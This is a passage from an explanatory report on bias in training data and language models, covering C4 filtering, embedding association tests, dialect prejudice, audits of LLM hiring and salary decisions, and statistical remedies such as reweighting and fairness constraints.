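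But the word list isn't the main reason for the shortage. Pages in African American English made up 0.07% of the finished collection, so they made up only about 0.11% before the creators applied the list. Either few such pages were in the snapshot or the earlier filters had already removed them. The dialect program may also have missed some, because it was trained on tweets and most web pages are more formal.

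The filter was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. When the researchers read a sample of removed pages, they found nothing sexual or offensive in 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay". Most of these pages did contain such material, but the filter also removed discussions of same-sex marriage. In a larger sample of removed pages, only 31% were in groups of largely sexual text, and others concerned medicine, science or law.

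A word list also can't catch insults written in polite language. It can remove much of what a group writes while keeping much of what others write against that group.

### The word-association tests of 2016 and 2017

Researchers first measured these biases in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. A program calculates each list from the words that appear near that word, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) reports that when Bolukbasi and colleagues used word embeddings in 2016 to complete the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to...", the result was "homemaker".

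A year later, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published the Word Embedding Association Test. It compares a word $w$ with two sets of words, $A$ and $B$:

$$\text{score}(w) = \underset{a \text{ in } A}{\text{average}}\,\cos(w, a) \;-\; \underset{b \text{ in } B}{\text{average}}\,\cos(w, b)$$

The cosine measures how similar two lists of numbers are. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose $A$ contains "he" and "man", and $B$ contains "she" and "woman". If "engineer" has cosines of 0.40 and 0.36 with the male words and 0.28 and 0.24 with the female words, its score is the difference between the two averages, 0.38 − 0.26, or 0.12. The positive score means "engineer" is closer to the male words.

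To compare two sets of jobs, researchers subtract one set's average score from the other's and divide by the standard deviation of all the scores. If "programmer" scores 0.08, "nurse" −0.20 and "teacher" −0.04, the averages are 0.10 for the two technical jobs and −0.12 for the other two. Dividing the difference, 0.22, by the standard deviation, 0.144, gives an effect size of about 1.5. The effect size would be the same if every score were ten times smaller, so a large one shows that the associations are consistent but not that they are strong.

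*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports that Caliskan and colleagues found that words such as "brother" and "father" were closer to science words in word embeddings than their female equivalents were. They also found that European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, and *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) repeated this result with a larger vocabulary. Caliskan and colleagues concluded that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases", a line quoted in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019).

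Dodge and colleagues looked for a link between the text in C4 and a model's answers. They put 294,000 questions to a version of T5 that had been trained further to answer questions. Each question compared two people of different ethnicities, asking, for example, which of two women was a bad driver. The model tended to choose "Jewish" for the favourable answers and "Arab" for the unfavourable ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in pages from the *New York Times* and absent in pages from Al Jazeera, so its size depends on which websites are collected. But the researchers did not retrain the model on different pages, so they did not show that the text had caused the answers.

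### When the web misrepresents the world

The imprints are not always accurate. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) focuses on age because the US Census provides a true figure for comparison. The census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce, but women appear younger than men online across occupations. According to Science Media Centre Spain (2025), the study covered 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube, and nine language models trained on text from sources such as Reddit and Wikipedia.

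The researchers also had ChatGPT write about 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, using male and female names. It made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average, according to Nature Asia, the journal's regional press service. The women's résumés also showed less experience (Stanford University, 2025). When the researchers asked ChatGPT to rate the résumés, it scored older men higher than women.

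A model trained on a representative sample of workers would not have picked up this age gap, whereas an image search for "CEO" that showed 5% women would have matched the facts. The ratings are harder to interpret because ChatGPT had already given the men more experience, so it may have rated the women lower for a gap it had created. An employer who uses a model both to write and to assess résumés or profiles could get the same result.

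### Judging people by their dialect

A person's writing can reveal their background even if they never state it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers of different dialects. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English, matching "they be feelin too real" with "they feel too real", for example. They then measured how likely a model was to describe the writer of each version with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent". They got similar results when they compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects. The study covered 12 models, from GPT-2 to a June 2023 version of GPT-4.

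When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 favoured the words "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For writers of African American English, its top words were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, the words linked to the dialect most closely resembled the stereotypes that Americans reported in a 1933 study.

The researchers then had the models make decisions about the writers. The models matched writers of African American English with jobs such as cook and guard, and writers of standard English with jobs such as professor and economist. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was the defendant's tweet, the models chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty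 in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

The models had little more than a single tweet to go on, unlike a court, so they may have relied on dialect more than they would with a full case file. The results are still good evidence of an association, because the paired tweets had the same meaning. The researchers also tested whether the results came from a general negative response to any dialect or any departure from standard English, and found that this could not fully explain them.

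The top words that T5, one of the models tested, gave for writers of African American English were "dirty", "ignorant", "rude", "stupid" and "lazy". T5 was trained on C4, where fewer than one page in a thousand was in the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that models pick up such stereotypes partly from web pages that imitate the dialect to mock it. If filters remove much of what its speakers write, mockery could make up a larger share of what is left, though nobody has measured this in C4.

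"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" tested what later training changed by comparing GPT-3, which had not been trained on human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which had. It scored the words each model preferred for describing people from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the models were asked directly about African Americans, the average rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When they were given text in African American English and asked about the speaker, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, which could easily be chance.

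Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to hide their racism. A simpler reading is that raters marked down openly racist statements but rarely saw replies in which the model judged someone by dialect. The two models may also have differed in other ways. Whatever the mechanism, testing the models only with questions about African Americans would have shown a large improvement and missed the remaining bias.

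### Fourteen models and identical résumés

In a paired-résumé audit, researchers submit résumés that are identical except for a detail that signals identity, usually the name. Economists developed the method to test human employers. In a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

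Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 language models from eight developers, released between May 2023 and April 2026. They used 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and made four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. The names came mostly from lists used in earlier experiments. Each model played a hiring manager who saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

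Gaps are in percentage points. Positive gaps favour white names or men, and negative gaps favour Black names or women. "n.s." means not statistically significant. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how often a model gave different answers to the white and Black applicants in a pair.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap | Pairs by race with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
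| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) | 7.4% |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 | 11.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 | 3.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (n.s.) | 8.1% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | no result | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
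| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.41 | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | −0.63 | 5.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names and men. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and none significantly favoured white names. Two of those nine results, for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, are no longer significant after correction for the number of models tested. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results significantly favoured women (nine after the correction), and the other two showed no significant gap.

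Gao and colleagues compare GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap with a recent experiment on large American employers, which found a gap of 1.6 percentage points within the same employer. The model's gap was similar in percentage points, but it approved 91% of applicants, so white names received only about 2% more callbacks. The model favored white names, as human employers did, but the relative difference was much smaller than in the 2004 experiment.

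Most of the other gaps are small. The clear exception is Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap. The model accepted 25% of applicants overall, so a gap of 5.8 points implies that it accepted about 22% of men and 28% of women. The men's rate is then 79% of the women's, just below the four-fifths threshold. An audit of the same model by race alone would have found no significant gap.

A model with a gap near zero can still be influenced by names. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two applicants different answers in 7.4% of pairs, more often than GPT-3.5-turbo did. In 871 pairs it accepted only the white applicant and in 904 only the Black one, so the differences almost cancelled out. These decisions are arbitrary for the individual applicant, even if the model isn't consistently prejudiced against either group.

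The averages may also hide differences between men and women of the same race, because Gao and colleagues report one race gap per model for both sexes combined. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier audit of about 361,000 résumés in which a GPT model gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones.

### Did post-training reverse the bias?

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' post-training first shifted models from favouring white names to favouring Black ones, and then towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account, with race gaps of +2.12 in 2023, −0.61 in 2024 and −0.14 in 2026, where a positive gap favours white names. The one model that favoured white names also favoured men, which fits the account too, since a general effort to avoid discrimination would probably affect both biases.

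But this is an inference, because the study did not compare any model before and after post-training. The newer models also learned from different text and differ in size and design. The only older model in the comparison, GPT-3.5, had already been trained on human feedback, so the explanation would have to be a change in that training, not just the addition of it. The two Llama models came out four months apart, but the smaller one's race gap was 3.01 points and the larger one's only 0.16. GLM-5.1, the newest model tested, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names, which doesn't fit a general move towards neutrality.

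Another possibility is that newer models recognise the test. Some of the names come from experiments that many websites discuss, and a model trained on those pages may associate the names with discrimination. Researchers could check this by repeating the audit with new names, and could test the main explanation by auditing the same model at successive stages of training.

The model's instructions also matter. Keita and colleagues report that Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working when they added realistic details to the hiring task. The resulting gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points and favoured Black and female candidates. Most of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' audit showed gaps in the same direction, but the largest race gap in that audit was only a quarter of that size. The short, standard prompt that Gao and colleagues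 used may therefore understate the gaps that would occur in an employer's own system.

### The same résumé at a different salary

Keita and colleagues asked models to suggest a salary instead of giving a yes or no, and the models suggested higher salaries for men. The researchers took 2,484 anonymous résumés and made 12 versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) evaluated every version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in the role of a senior human resources expert trained in fairness.

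The average salary estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by between 0.98% and 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. It was also higher within each of the six groups. Having the model play the fairness-trained expert did not reliably narrow the gap. Telling the model to use only the name, while still showing it the whole résumé, usually widened the gap.

The male versions of the résumés had a male name, "Mr." and "he/him", but also words such as "decisive" and "technical lead". The female versions had words such as "empathetic" and "people manager". To separate the effect of these words from that of the name, the researchers also made mixed versions of 300 résumés, with a man's name and the female-coded words or the reverse. GPT-3.5 was no longer available, so this experiment covered four models. The table shows how much each change raised the salary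 estimate.

| Model and role | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, recruiter | −0.41% (n.s.) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek, recruiter | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama, recruiter | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral, recruiter | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |
| GPT-4o-mini, senior expert | −0.19% (n.s.) | +1.49% | +1.29% |
| DeepSeek, senior expert | +0.45% (n.s.) | +1.51% | +1.96% |
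| Llama, senior expert | +1.99% | +1.68% | +3.67% |
| Mistral, senior expert | +0.47% (n.s.) | +2.85% | +3.32% |

The words raised the estimate in all eight cases. The name, title and pronouns had a significant effect in only four, where they accounted for 32% to 59% of the gap. For Mistral as a recruiter, for example, they added 1.19 of the 3.67 points, or about a third. In the other four cases, the words accounted for all or most of the measured gap.

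Whether the effect of the words counts as gender bias depends on how people write. An employer might reasonably pay a technical lead more than a people manager. But if women describe themselves, or are described by others, in warmer terms than men with the same experience, the words become a proxy for gender, like the word in the résumé example that only women used. Keita and colleagues chose words that fit the stereotypes, mostly from lists written by a language model, and did not check them with human readers, so the size of the effect could be quite different on ordinary résumés.

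The distinction also partly resolves an apparent contradiction. GPT-4o-mini favoured women in Gao and colleagues' audit but gave the female versions lower salaries here. With the words held constant, its salary estimates showed no significant preference for men. DeepSeek's results are harder to reconcile. It favoured women for interviews by 2.12 points, but as a recruiter it raised the salary for a male name even when the words were the same. The two studies may have used different versions of DeepSeek, so their results may not be directly comparable.

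Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) give better evidence in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* that bias depends on what a model is asked to produce. Using 120 résumés, they asked the same models separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay. Only the name or pronouns changed, so descriptive words can't explain the results. Across all the models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired, and most models also rated them as better qualified. Yet most models recommended lower pay for women, with GPT-4 and Gemini as the exceptions. The average pay gap across all industries was under three cents in the dollar. The models are now old, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, but the study shows that one model can favour women on one question and men on another.

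Keita and colleagues found a similar mixture in the models' other answers. When asked for suitable jobs, the models suggested a managerial post first 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for the male versions of the résumé. In short written recommendations, they described the female versions more warmly and the male ones as more assertive. Most of this difference came from repeating words already in the résumé, although some models still described women more warmly after the researchers discounted those words.

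### How the wording of an advertisement changes the result

A model's bias can change with the job advertisement, even when the applicant's details stay the same. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) varied the advertisement and had six small models that anyone can download and run rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend the job to a candidate described only by gender or race.

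Half of 40 advertisements used "agentic" words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and half used "communal" words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Women's scores averaged 6.72 for the agentic advertisements and 7.53 for the communal ones. Men's scores rose less, from 6.85 to 7.11, which was not a significant change. Women therefore scored slightly lower than men for the agentic advertisements and higher for the communal ones. The job descriptions produced most of this effect, since there was no significant difference when the models were given only the job titles.

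For race, the researchers wrote two versions of 20 advertisements. One version welcomed applicants from under-represented backgrounds, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit".

| Average recommendation | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Black candidates | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic candidates | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian candidates | 8.26 | 6.69 |
| White candidates | 7.16 | 6.16 |

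The "cultural fit" wording mostly removed an advantage that candidates who aren't white had under the first wording. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty because those candidates' scores fell further than white candidates' scores. But their scores had started higher, and white candidates had the lowest average under both wordings. Mistral was an exception, as it scored the other groups 1.27 points below white candidates under the "cultural fit" wording.

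These effects are probably larger than an employer would see, because real résumés give a model much more to consider than a single label. A model can also reasonably recommend an advertisement more strongly to minority applicants when the advertisement welcomes them. The gender result is harder to defend, because the word "competitive" doesn't make a job less suitable for a woman.

The old word associations are still there, too. Kitahara and Yamaguchi applied the 2017 test to two recent embedding models and found that the agentic advertisements were closer to male words, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45. They also cite a 2024 study in which software that uses embeddings to search résumés favoured white names in 85% of comparisons. Gao and colleagues found the opposite in most newer chat models. A company could use both in the same hiring process, with the embedding software finding candidates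 and a chat model assessing them.

### What an audit has to test

Bias in the training text doesn't determine which groups the finished model will favour. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names and men but the newer models did not, and the bias in the web's text is unlikely to have reversed within a year or so. With Amazon's recruiting tool, past applications were a much more direct guide to the result.

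The training text still matters. The dialect results suggest that post-training mainly changes the behaviour developers look for, and that other associations from the text can remain. Reversing a bias is also unfair, because an applicant can then lose an interview for having a white or male name.

A model can make unfair decisions even when an audit finds no average gap. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four recent models résumés with Indian surnames and found no significant overall difference between surnames from legally protected castes and tribes and other surnames. But GPT-oss-120b gave one version of an IT worker's résumé a score of 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". Other differences went the opposite way. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the same model had almost no race gap but gave different answers in 11.7% of pairs.

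An employer would therefore need to test the model it uses, with its own prompts and advertisements, on every kind of answer it relies on. New York City's audit law requires only a comparison of selection rates or scores. A model that chose women and men equally often could pass this test while recommending lower salaries for the women.

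## Finding and correcting a biased sample

No single test detects every kind of sample bias, and correcting one kind can leave another in place. Developers can look for bias in four steps: document how they collected the data, compare the sample with an outside count of the population, measure errors by group, and check the label against a better measure of what it is meant to represent. The fourth step is needed because a dataset can pass the first three and still be badly biased.

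### What each test can miss

Researchers have proposed two standard forms of documentation. A datasheet records a dataset's origin, contents, collection method and intended use. A model card summarises how a trained model behaves, including its results for separate groups. *Smart Data Portfolios* (Yalta and Yalta, 2026) credits both with making individual datasets and models more transparent, but says they leave largely open how an institution should choose and combine several sources. Documentation also depends on readers asking the right questions. An accurate datasheet for the cost-based health algorithm would have listed medical spending as the label, but a reader would still have had to ask whether patients with the same spending were equally ill.

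A sample can be compared with an outside count of the population, such as a census or a hospital's list of patients. It's easy to pick the wrong population, since a sample that matches the whole country may not match the people who apply for a particular job. Comparing one characteristic at a time can also miss a gap. A sample of 50 Black men and 50 white women has equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of Black and white people, but no Black women. The comparison also can't detect faulty labels, because it only counts people.

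Differences in error rates can also average out when groups are combined. Suppose a model is always right about Black men and white women but wrong about 20% of Black women and 20% of white men. If the four groups are the same size, the error rate is 10% for men, for women, for Black people and for white people, so the difference appears only when the four groups are tested separately.

The number of groups grows quickly when an auditor combines characteristics. Two sexes, six ethnic groups, five age bands and the presence or absence of a disability make 120 groups. A test set of 6,000 people would average 50 people per group, with far fewer in the rarest. If the auditor compares every group with the rest at the usual 5% level of significance, about six will look different by chance even if the model treats everyone alike. A stricter standard prevents most of these false alarms but makes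 real gaps harder to detect.

Error rates also depend on the label, so the last step is to find a better measure for at least some of the people. An employer whose model predicts supervisors' ratings could give 200 employees the same task, have someone mark the results without knowing who did them, and check whether women and men with equal marks have equal ratings. The new measure may also have faults, and many fields have no better measure than the label.

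Skipping this step can make an ineffective remedy look good. In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) describe a program that adds a chosen bias to data assumed to be sound, trains a model and compares the model's predictions with the original labels. In one demonstration, they left out examples from one group and then applied a common remedy, which removes the correlation between group membership and the other features. The remedy seemed to help more as the bias grew when they tested the model on the biased data, but the model was not significantly better on the original data.

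### Reweighting

Reweighting, which also underlies the correction to the urn model of policing, is the usual remedy when a sample includes every kind of person but in the wrong proportions. Du and Wu (2021), in *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias*, give each example the weight

$$w = \frac{P(\text{selected})}{P(\text{selected} \mid \text{features, group})}$$

The numerator is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the population ends up in the sample, and the denominator is that chance for a person with these features from this group.

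Suppose a population of 10,000 is split equally between groups A and B, and a sample of 100 contains 90 people from A and 10 from B. The sample includes 1% of the population, but 1.8% of group A and 0.2% of group B. Dividing the overall rate by each group's rate gives a weight of 1/1.8, or about 0.556, for each person in A and 1/0.2, or 5, for each person in B. Each group then has a total weight of 50, which matches the equal split in the population.

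The correct proportions come at the cost of precision. Survey statisticians measure this cost by the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{100^2}{90 \times 0.556^2 + 10 \times 5^2} = 36$$

An average calculated from the weighted sample is about as precise as one from a random sample of 36 people, because the ten people from group B carry half the total weight. An unusual person in group B affects the average nine times as much as an equally unusual person in group A.

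The formula is valid only if selection doesn't depend on the label once the features and group are known, so it would fail if a loan officer chose applicants using unrecorded hunches. It also requires overlap, meaning everyone in the population had some chance of selection.

Developers rarely know the chances of selection, but they can estimate them if they have unlabelled data on the population. If 500 people in the population share a combination of features and 5 of them are in the sample, the estimated chance is 1%. Estimates for rare combinations will be poor, so Du and Wu train the model to do well even under the worst selection chances within a margin of error around the estimates. Without population data, they have to assume that similar people had the same chance of selection and that no one's chance was too far from the average.

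A fairness test should also use the sample weights. Suppose 80% of both groups in the sample have high incomes, but in the population the figures are 80% for group A and 50% for group B. If a lender's model approves everyone with a high income and no one else, it will appear to meet demographic parity because it approves 80% of each group in the sample. In use, it will approve 80% of group A but only 50% of group B.

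### When a fairness rule makes a model more accurate

The most accurate model on biased data may not be the most accurate one in reality, so a fairness rule can improve real accuracy, even though developers often expect it to reduce accuracy by limiting the models they can choose from. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that requiring equal true positive rates, known as equal opportunity, can allow training to recover the best model for the unbiased population.

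Their theorem rests on strong assumptions. The best possible rule may differ between groups A and B, but it accepts the same share of each group and makes random errors at the same rate in each. The two groups therefore have equal success rates. The data on group A are accurate, but in group B some people are missing and some successes are recorded as failures. The chance of either problem may depend on whether a person would succeed, but not on any of their features. The model may use group membership, and the supply of data is unlimited.

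Suppose 800 applicants come from group A and 200 from group B, and half of each group have strong applications. Eighty percent of the strong applicants would succeed, compared with 20% of the weak ones, so the best rule is to accept the strong applicants. But a prejudiced assessor has recorded half of group B's successes as failures.

| Group B | Would succeed | Recorded as successes | Recorded as failures |
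|---|---|---|---|
| 100 strong applicants | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| 100 weak applicants | 20 | 10 | 90 |

More than half of group B's strong applicants now have a failure on record. The next table compares four possible rules. Its true positive rates are calculated from the recorded labels because the developer has no others.

| Rule | Errors according to the records | Real errors | True positive rate, A and B |
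|---|---|---|---|
| Accept strong applicants from both groups | 230 | 200 | 80% and 80% |
| Accept strong applicants from A only | 210 | 260 | 80% and 0% |
| Accept nobody | 450 | 500 | 0% and 0% |
| Accept everybody | 550 | 500 | 100% and 100% |

Ordinary training would reject everyone in group B, because doing so gives the fewest errors according to the records. Under equal opportunity, a model that rejects everyone in B would have to reject everyone in A too, which would add 240 errors. The best remaining choice is to accept the strong applicants from both groups, which also gives the fewest real errors.

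The method works because the assessor marked down strong and weak applicants at the same rate. Strong applicants still account for 80% of group B's recorded successes (40 of 50), so the measured true positive rate is correct even though many labels are wrong. If the assessor had marked down only strong applicants, they would account for 67% of recorded successes (40 of 60), and the best rule would look unfair.

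The theorem also requires group A to be large enough, and the best rule accurate enough, to outweigh the faulty data:

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big[(1-\eta)(1-2\nu)\beta_{+} - \eta\beta_{-}\big] > 0$$

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_{-} - \eta(1-2\nu)\beta_{+}\big] > 0$$

Here $r$ is group B's share of the population and $\eta$ is the best rule's error rate. $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$ are the shares of group B's true successes and true failures that remain in the data, and $\nu$ is the share of the remaining successes recorded as failures. If the upper inequality fails, the rule that does best in training will reject everybody, and if the lower one fails, it will accept everybody. In the example, the two sides come to 0.44 and 0.64. Both inequalities hold for any amount of these biases if group B is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time.

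Other remedies work in fewer cases. Equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates, can correct for missing successes but not for wrong labels. In the example, the best rule accepts 40% of the recorded failures in group B (60 of 150) and 20% of those in group A, so it violates equalized odds.

Reweighting can correct for wrong labels or missing records alone, but not always for both together. In a case based on Blum and Stangl's, 100 of 400 people in group B would succeed. Half of those 100 are recorded as failures, and 200 of the 300 people who would fail are missing from the data. The data then contain 50 recorded successes among 200 people, or 25%, the same share as in group A. Reweighting group B to match group A would change nothing, even though half of group B's successes are mislabeled.

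Blum and Stangl also call demographic parity inadequate. That is true when people are missing from the data, because the best rule then accepts a different share of each group's members in the data. The claim seems too strong when the only problem is wrong labels. The best rule in the example accepts exactly half of each group, so requiring equal selection rates would have found it too.

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, worked out when demographic parity recovers the best rule. For the original case, they proved that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. They then extended the original theorem to cases where the best rule is less reliable for some applicants than for others, as long as its error rate stays below a fixed limit of less than one half and the groups still have equal success rates. They also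 proved versions for any data, if the model may decline to decide a small fraction of cases, and for any class of models, if the most accurate one is already fair and robust.

Their proof also makes it easier to see what the fairness rule does. If a person in group B has a true chance of success $q$, the biased records will show

$$q' = \frac{(1-\nu)\,q}{q + (\beta_{-}/\beta_{+})(1-q)}$$

In the example, this turns 80% into 40% and 20% into 10%. The numbers are wrong, but they still rank the applicants correctly, so a separate cutoff for group B between 10% and 40% would give the right decisions. Requiring equal true positive rates during training leads to such a cutoff.

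### How much data the theorem needs in practice

Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues used their program to test the equalized odds version of the theorem with limited data. They simulated a population that was 20% group B, then deleted some of group B's successes. The model had only seven parameters. They measured how often its decisions agreed with those of the best rule, averaged over 50 runs and all levels of bias.

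| Training examples | Agreement with the best rule |
|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% |

With 300 examples and 90% of group B's successes deleted, the model agreed with the best rule on only about 64% of group B. Even with 3,000 examples, ordinary training did better than training with the fairness rule when no more than 20% of those successes were missing. A developer with a small dataset and a mild bias could therefore make the model worse by adding the fairness rule. The simulation was a hard case, though, because even the best rule was wrong 40% of the time. A less noisy problem would probably need less data.

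The method failed when the groups' true success rates differed. Even with 30,000 examples, the model moved further from the best rule as the difference grew. More data can't solve this, because the best rule no longer satisfies equalized odds.

The theorem gives good reason to doubt that fairness always reduces accuracy. It's less reliable as a method for correcting bias, because it assumes that the groups have equal success rates, which can't be checked from biased records. Blum and Stangl suggest that the assumption may be reasonable where outside evidence supports it, as with some crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates.

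### Correcting labels with weights

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, try to recover the true labels more directly. They make two assumptions. The true labels satisfy whichever fairness rule the developer has chosen, and the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as they can be, given the amount of bias they contain. The second assumption describes an assessor who tries to be accurate but has a prejudice. Under these assumptions,

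$$P_{\text{true}}(y \mid x) \propto P_{\text{recorded}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\lambda c(x,y)}$$

where $c$ expresses the fairness rule and $\lambda$ is the strength of the correction. With several rules, the exponent is a sum of such terms. For demographic parity, the formula means that the bias multiplied everyone's odds of a favourable label by a constant that depends only on their group.

Suppose 90 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and the panel accepts 60 from group A and 30 from group B. If the groups are equally qualified, the right correction gives a weight of 1/3 to each acceptance in A and each rejection in B, and 2/3 to each rejection in A and each acceptance in B. The acceptances in each group then have a total weight of 20, and so do the rejections.

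The developer doesn't need to know $\lambda$ in advance. They first train the model without a correction, measure how far its selection rates are from equal, adjust $\lambda$, recalculate the weights and train again. Jiang and Nachum report that this method outperformed standard methods on common test datasets. They also see a legal advantage in using weights, which leave every record unchanged, because a court might regard changing the labels as falsifying data.

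However, the method provides no way to test its assumption about the true labels. If 60 people in group A and 30 in group B really were qualified, the panel's records would look the same, and the same weights would turn accurate data into biased data. For demographic parity, the assumption about the assessor also implies that prejudice against group B came with favouritism towards group A. The assessor in the previous example, who marked down group B but judged group A accurately, does not fit the model.

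### New data, synthetic data, separate cutoffs and a new target

**New data** helps most when it comes from the underrepresented group. In the reweighting example, adding 40 people from group B raises the effective sample size from 36 to 129, while adding 40 from group A raises it only to 37. However, the 2025 face recognition experiments by Neto and colleagues and the 2026 skin disease tests by Kunwor and colleagues suggest that group labels are only a rough guide to whom to add.

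**Synthetic data** consists of artificial records, usually generated by a program that imitates real ones. It is cheaper than collecting new data and can protect privacy, but the program can learn about a group only from the people in the sample. If it makes 990 artificial records from the ten people in group B, the resulting 1,000 records still contain information about only ten people. Including each real record nine times has the same effect as giving it nine times the weight. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues cite research in which such oversampling nevertheless improved both fairness and overall accuracy.

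Synthetic data can add new information if its makers know something the sample doesn't show. For example, they can change the lighting in a photograph because they know lighting doesn't change who the person is, or swap the name on a résumé because the name shouldn't affect the score. Synthetic data is also useful for testing a remedy, as in the simulations above, because the researchers know the true labels.

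**Separate cutoffs** for each group don't require retraining. In Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues' simulations, these cutoffs performed about as well as building the fairness rule into training. They could also have narrowed the gap in false positives in the 2025 test of the UK police database. But they only help if the model ranks people within each group reasonably well. If a model has learned so little about group B that its scores are close to random, no cutoff will make those scores useful.

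The user also has to know each person's group when making the decision, and the law may forbid using that information. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

**Changing the target** is the most direct fix for a bad proxy, and it worked well for the health algorithm. But it requires someone to have recorded a better target, and it isn't clear that anyone had in the 2026 study of redness in skin photographs.

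When a model predicts the wrong target, choosing a better one is preferable to adding a fairness rule. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses cost as a proxy for need and then requires equal error rates across groups. The minority patients it selects could still be sicker than the other selected patients, because the error rates are also measured against cost.

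The table matches each fault with a remedy that can repair it.

| Fault | Remedy | What the remedy depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people from a group | Collect more of them | Sound labels |
| Every kind of person present, but in the wrong proportions | Reweighting | Selection that recorded features explain |
| Selection on factors nobody recorded | Accept or test some people at random | Willingness to bear the cost |
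| Successes missing or marked down at one rate throughout a group | Equal true positive rates in training | Equal true success rates and plenty of data |
| Assessors who favoured one group | Label correction by weights | True labels that meet the chosen fairness rule |
| A proxy that means different things for different groups | A new target | A better measure |
| Scores that rank each group correctly but run lower in one | Separate cutoffs | Knowing each person's group, and permission to use it |

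None of these can settle what to do about historical bias, which still requires a judgement about values.

### Why auditors need sensitive data

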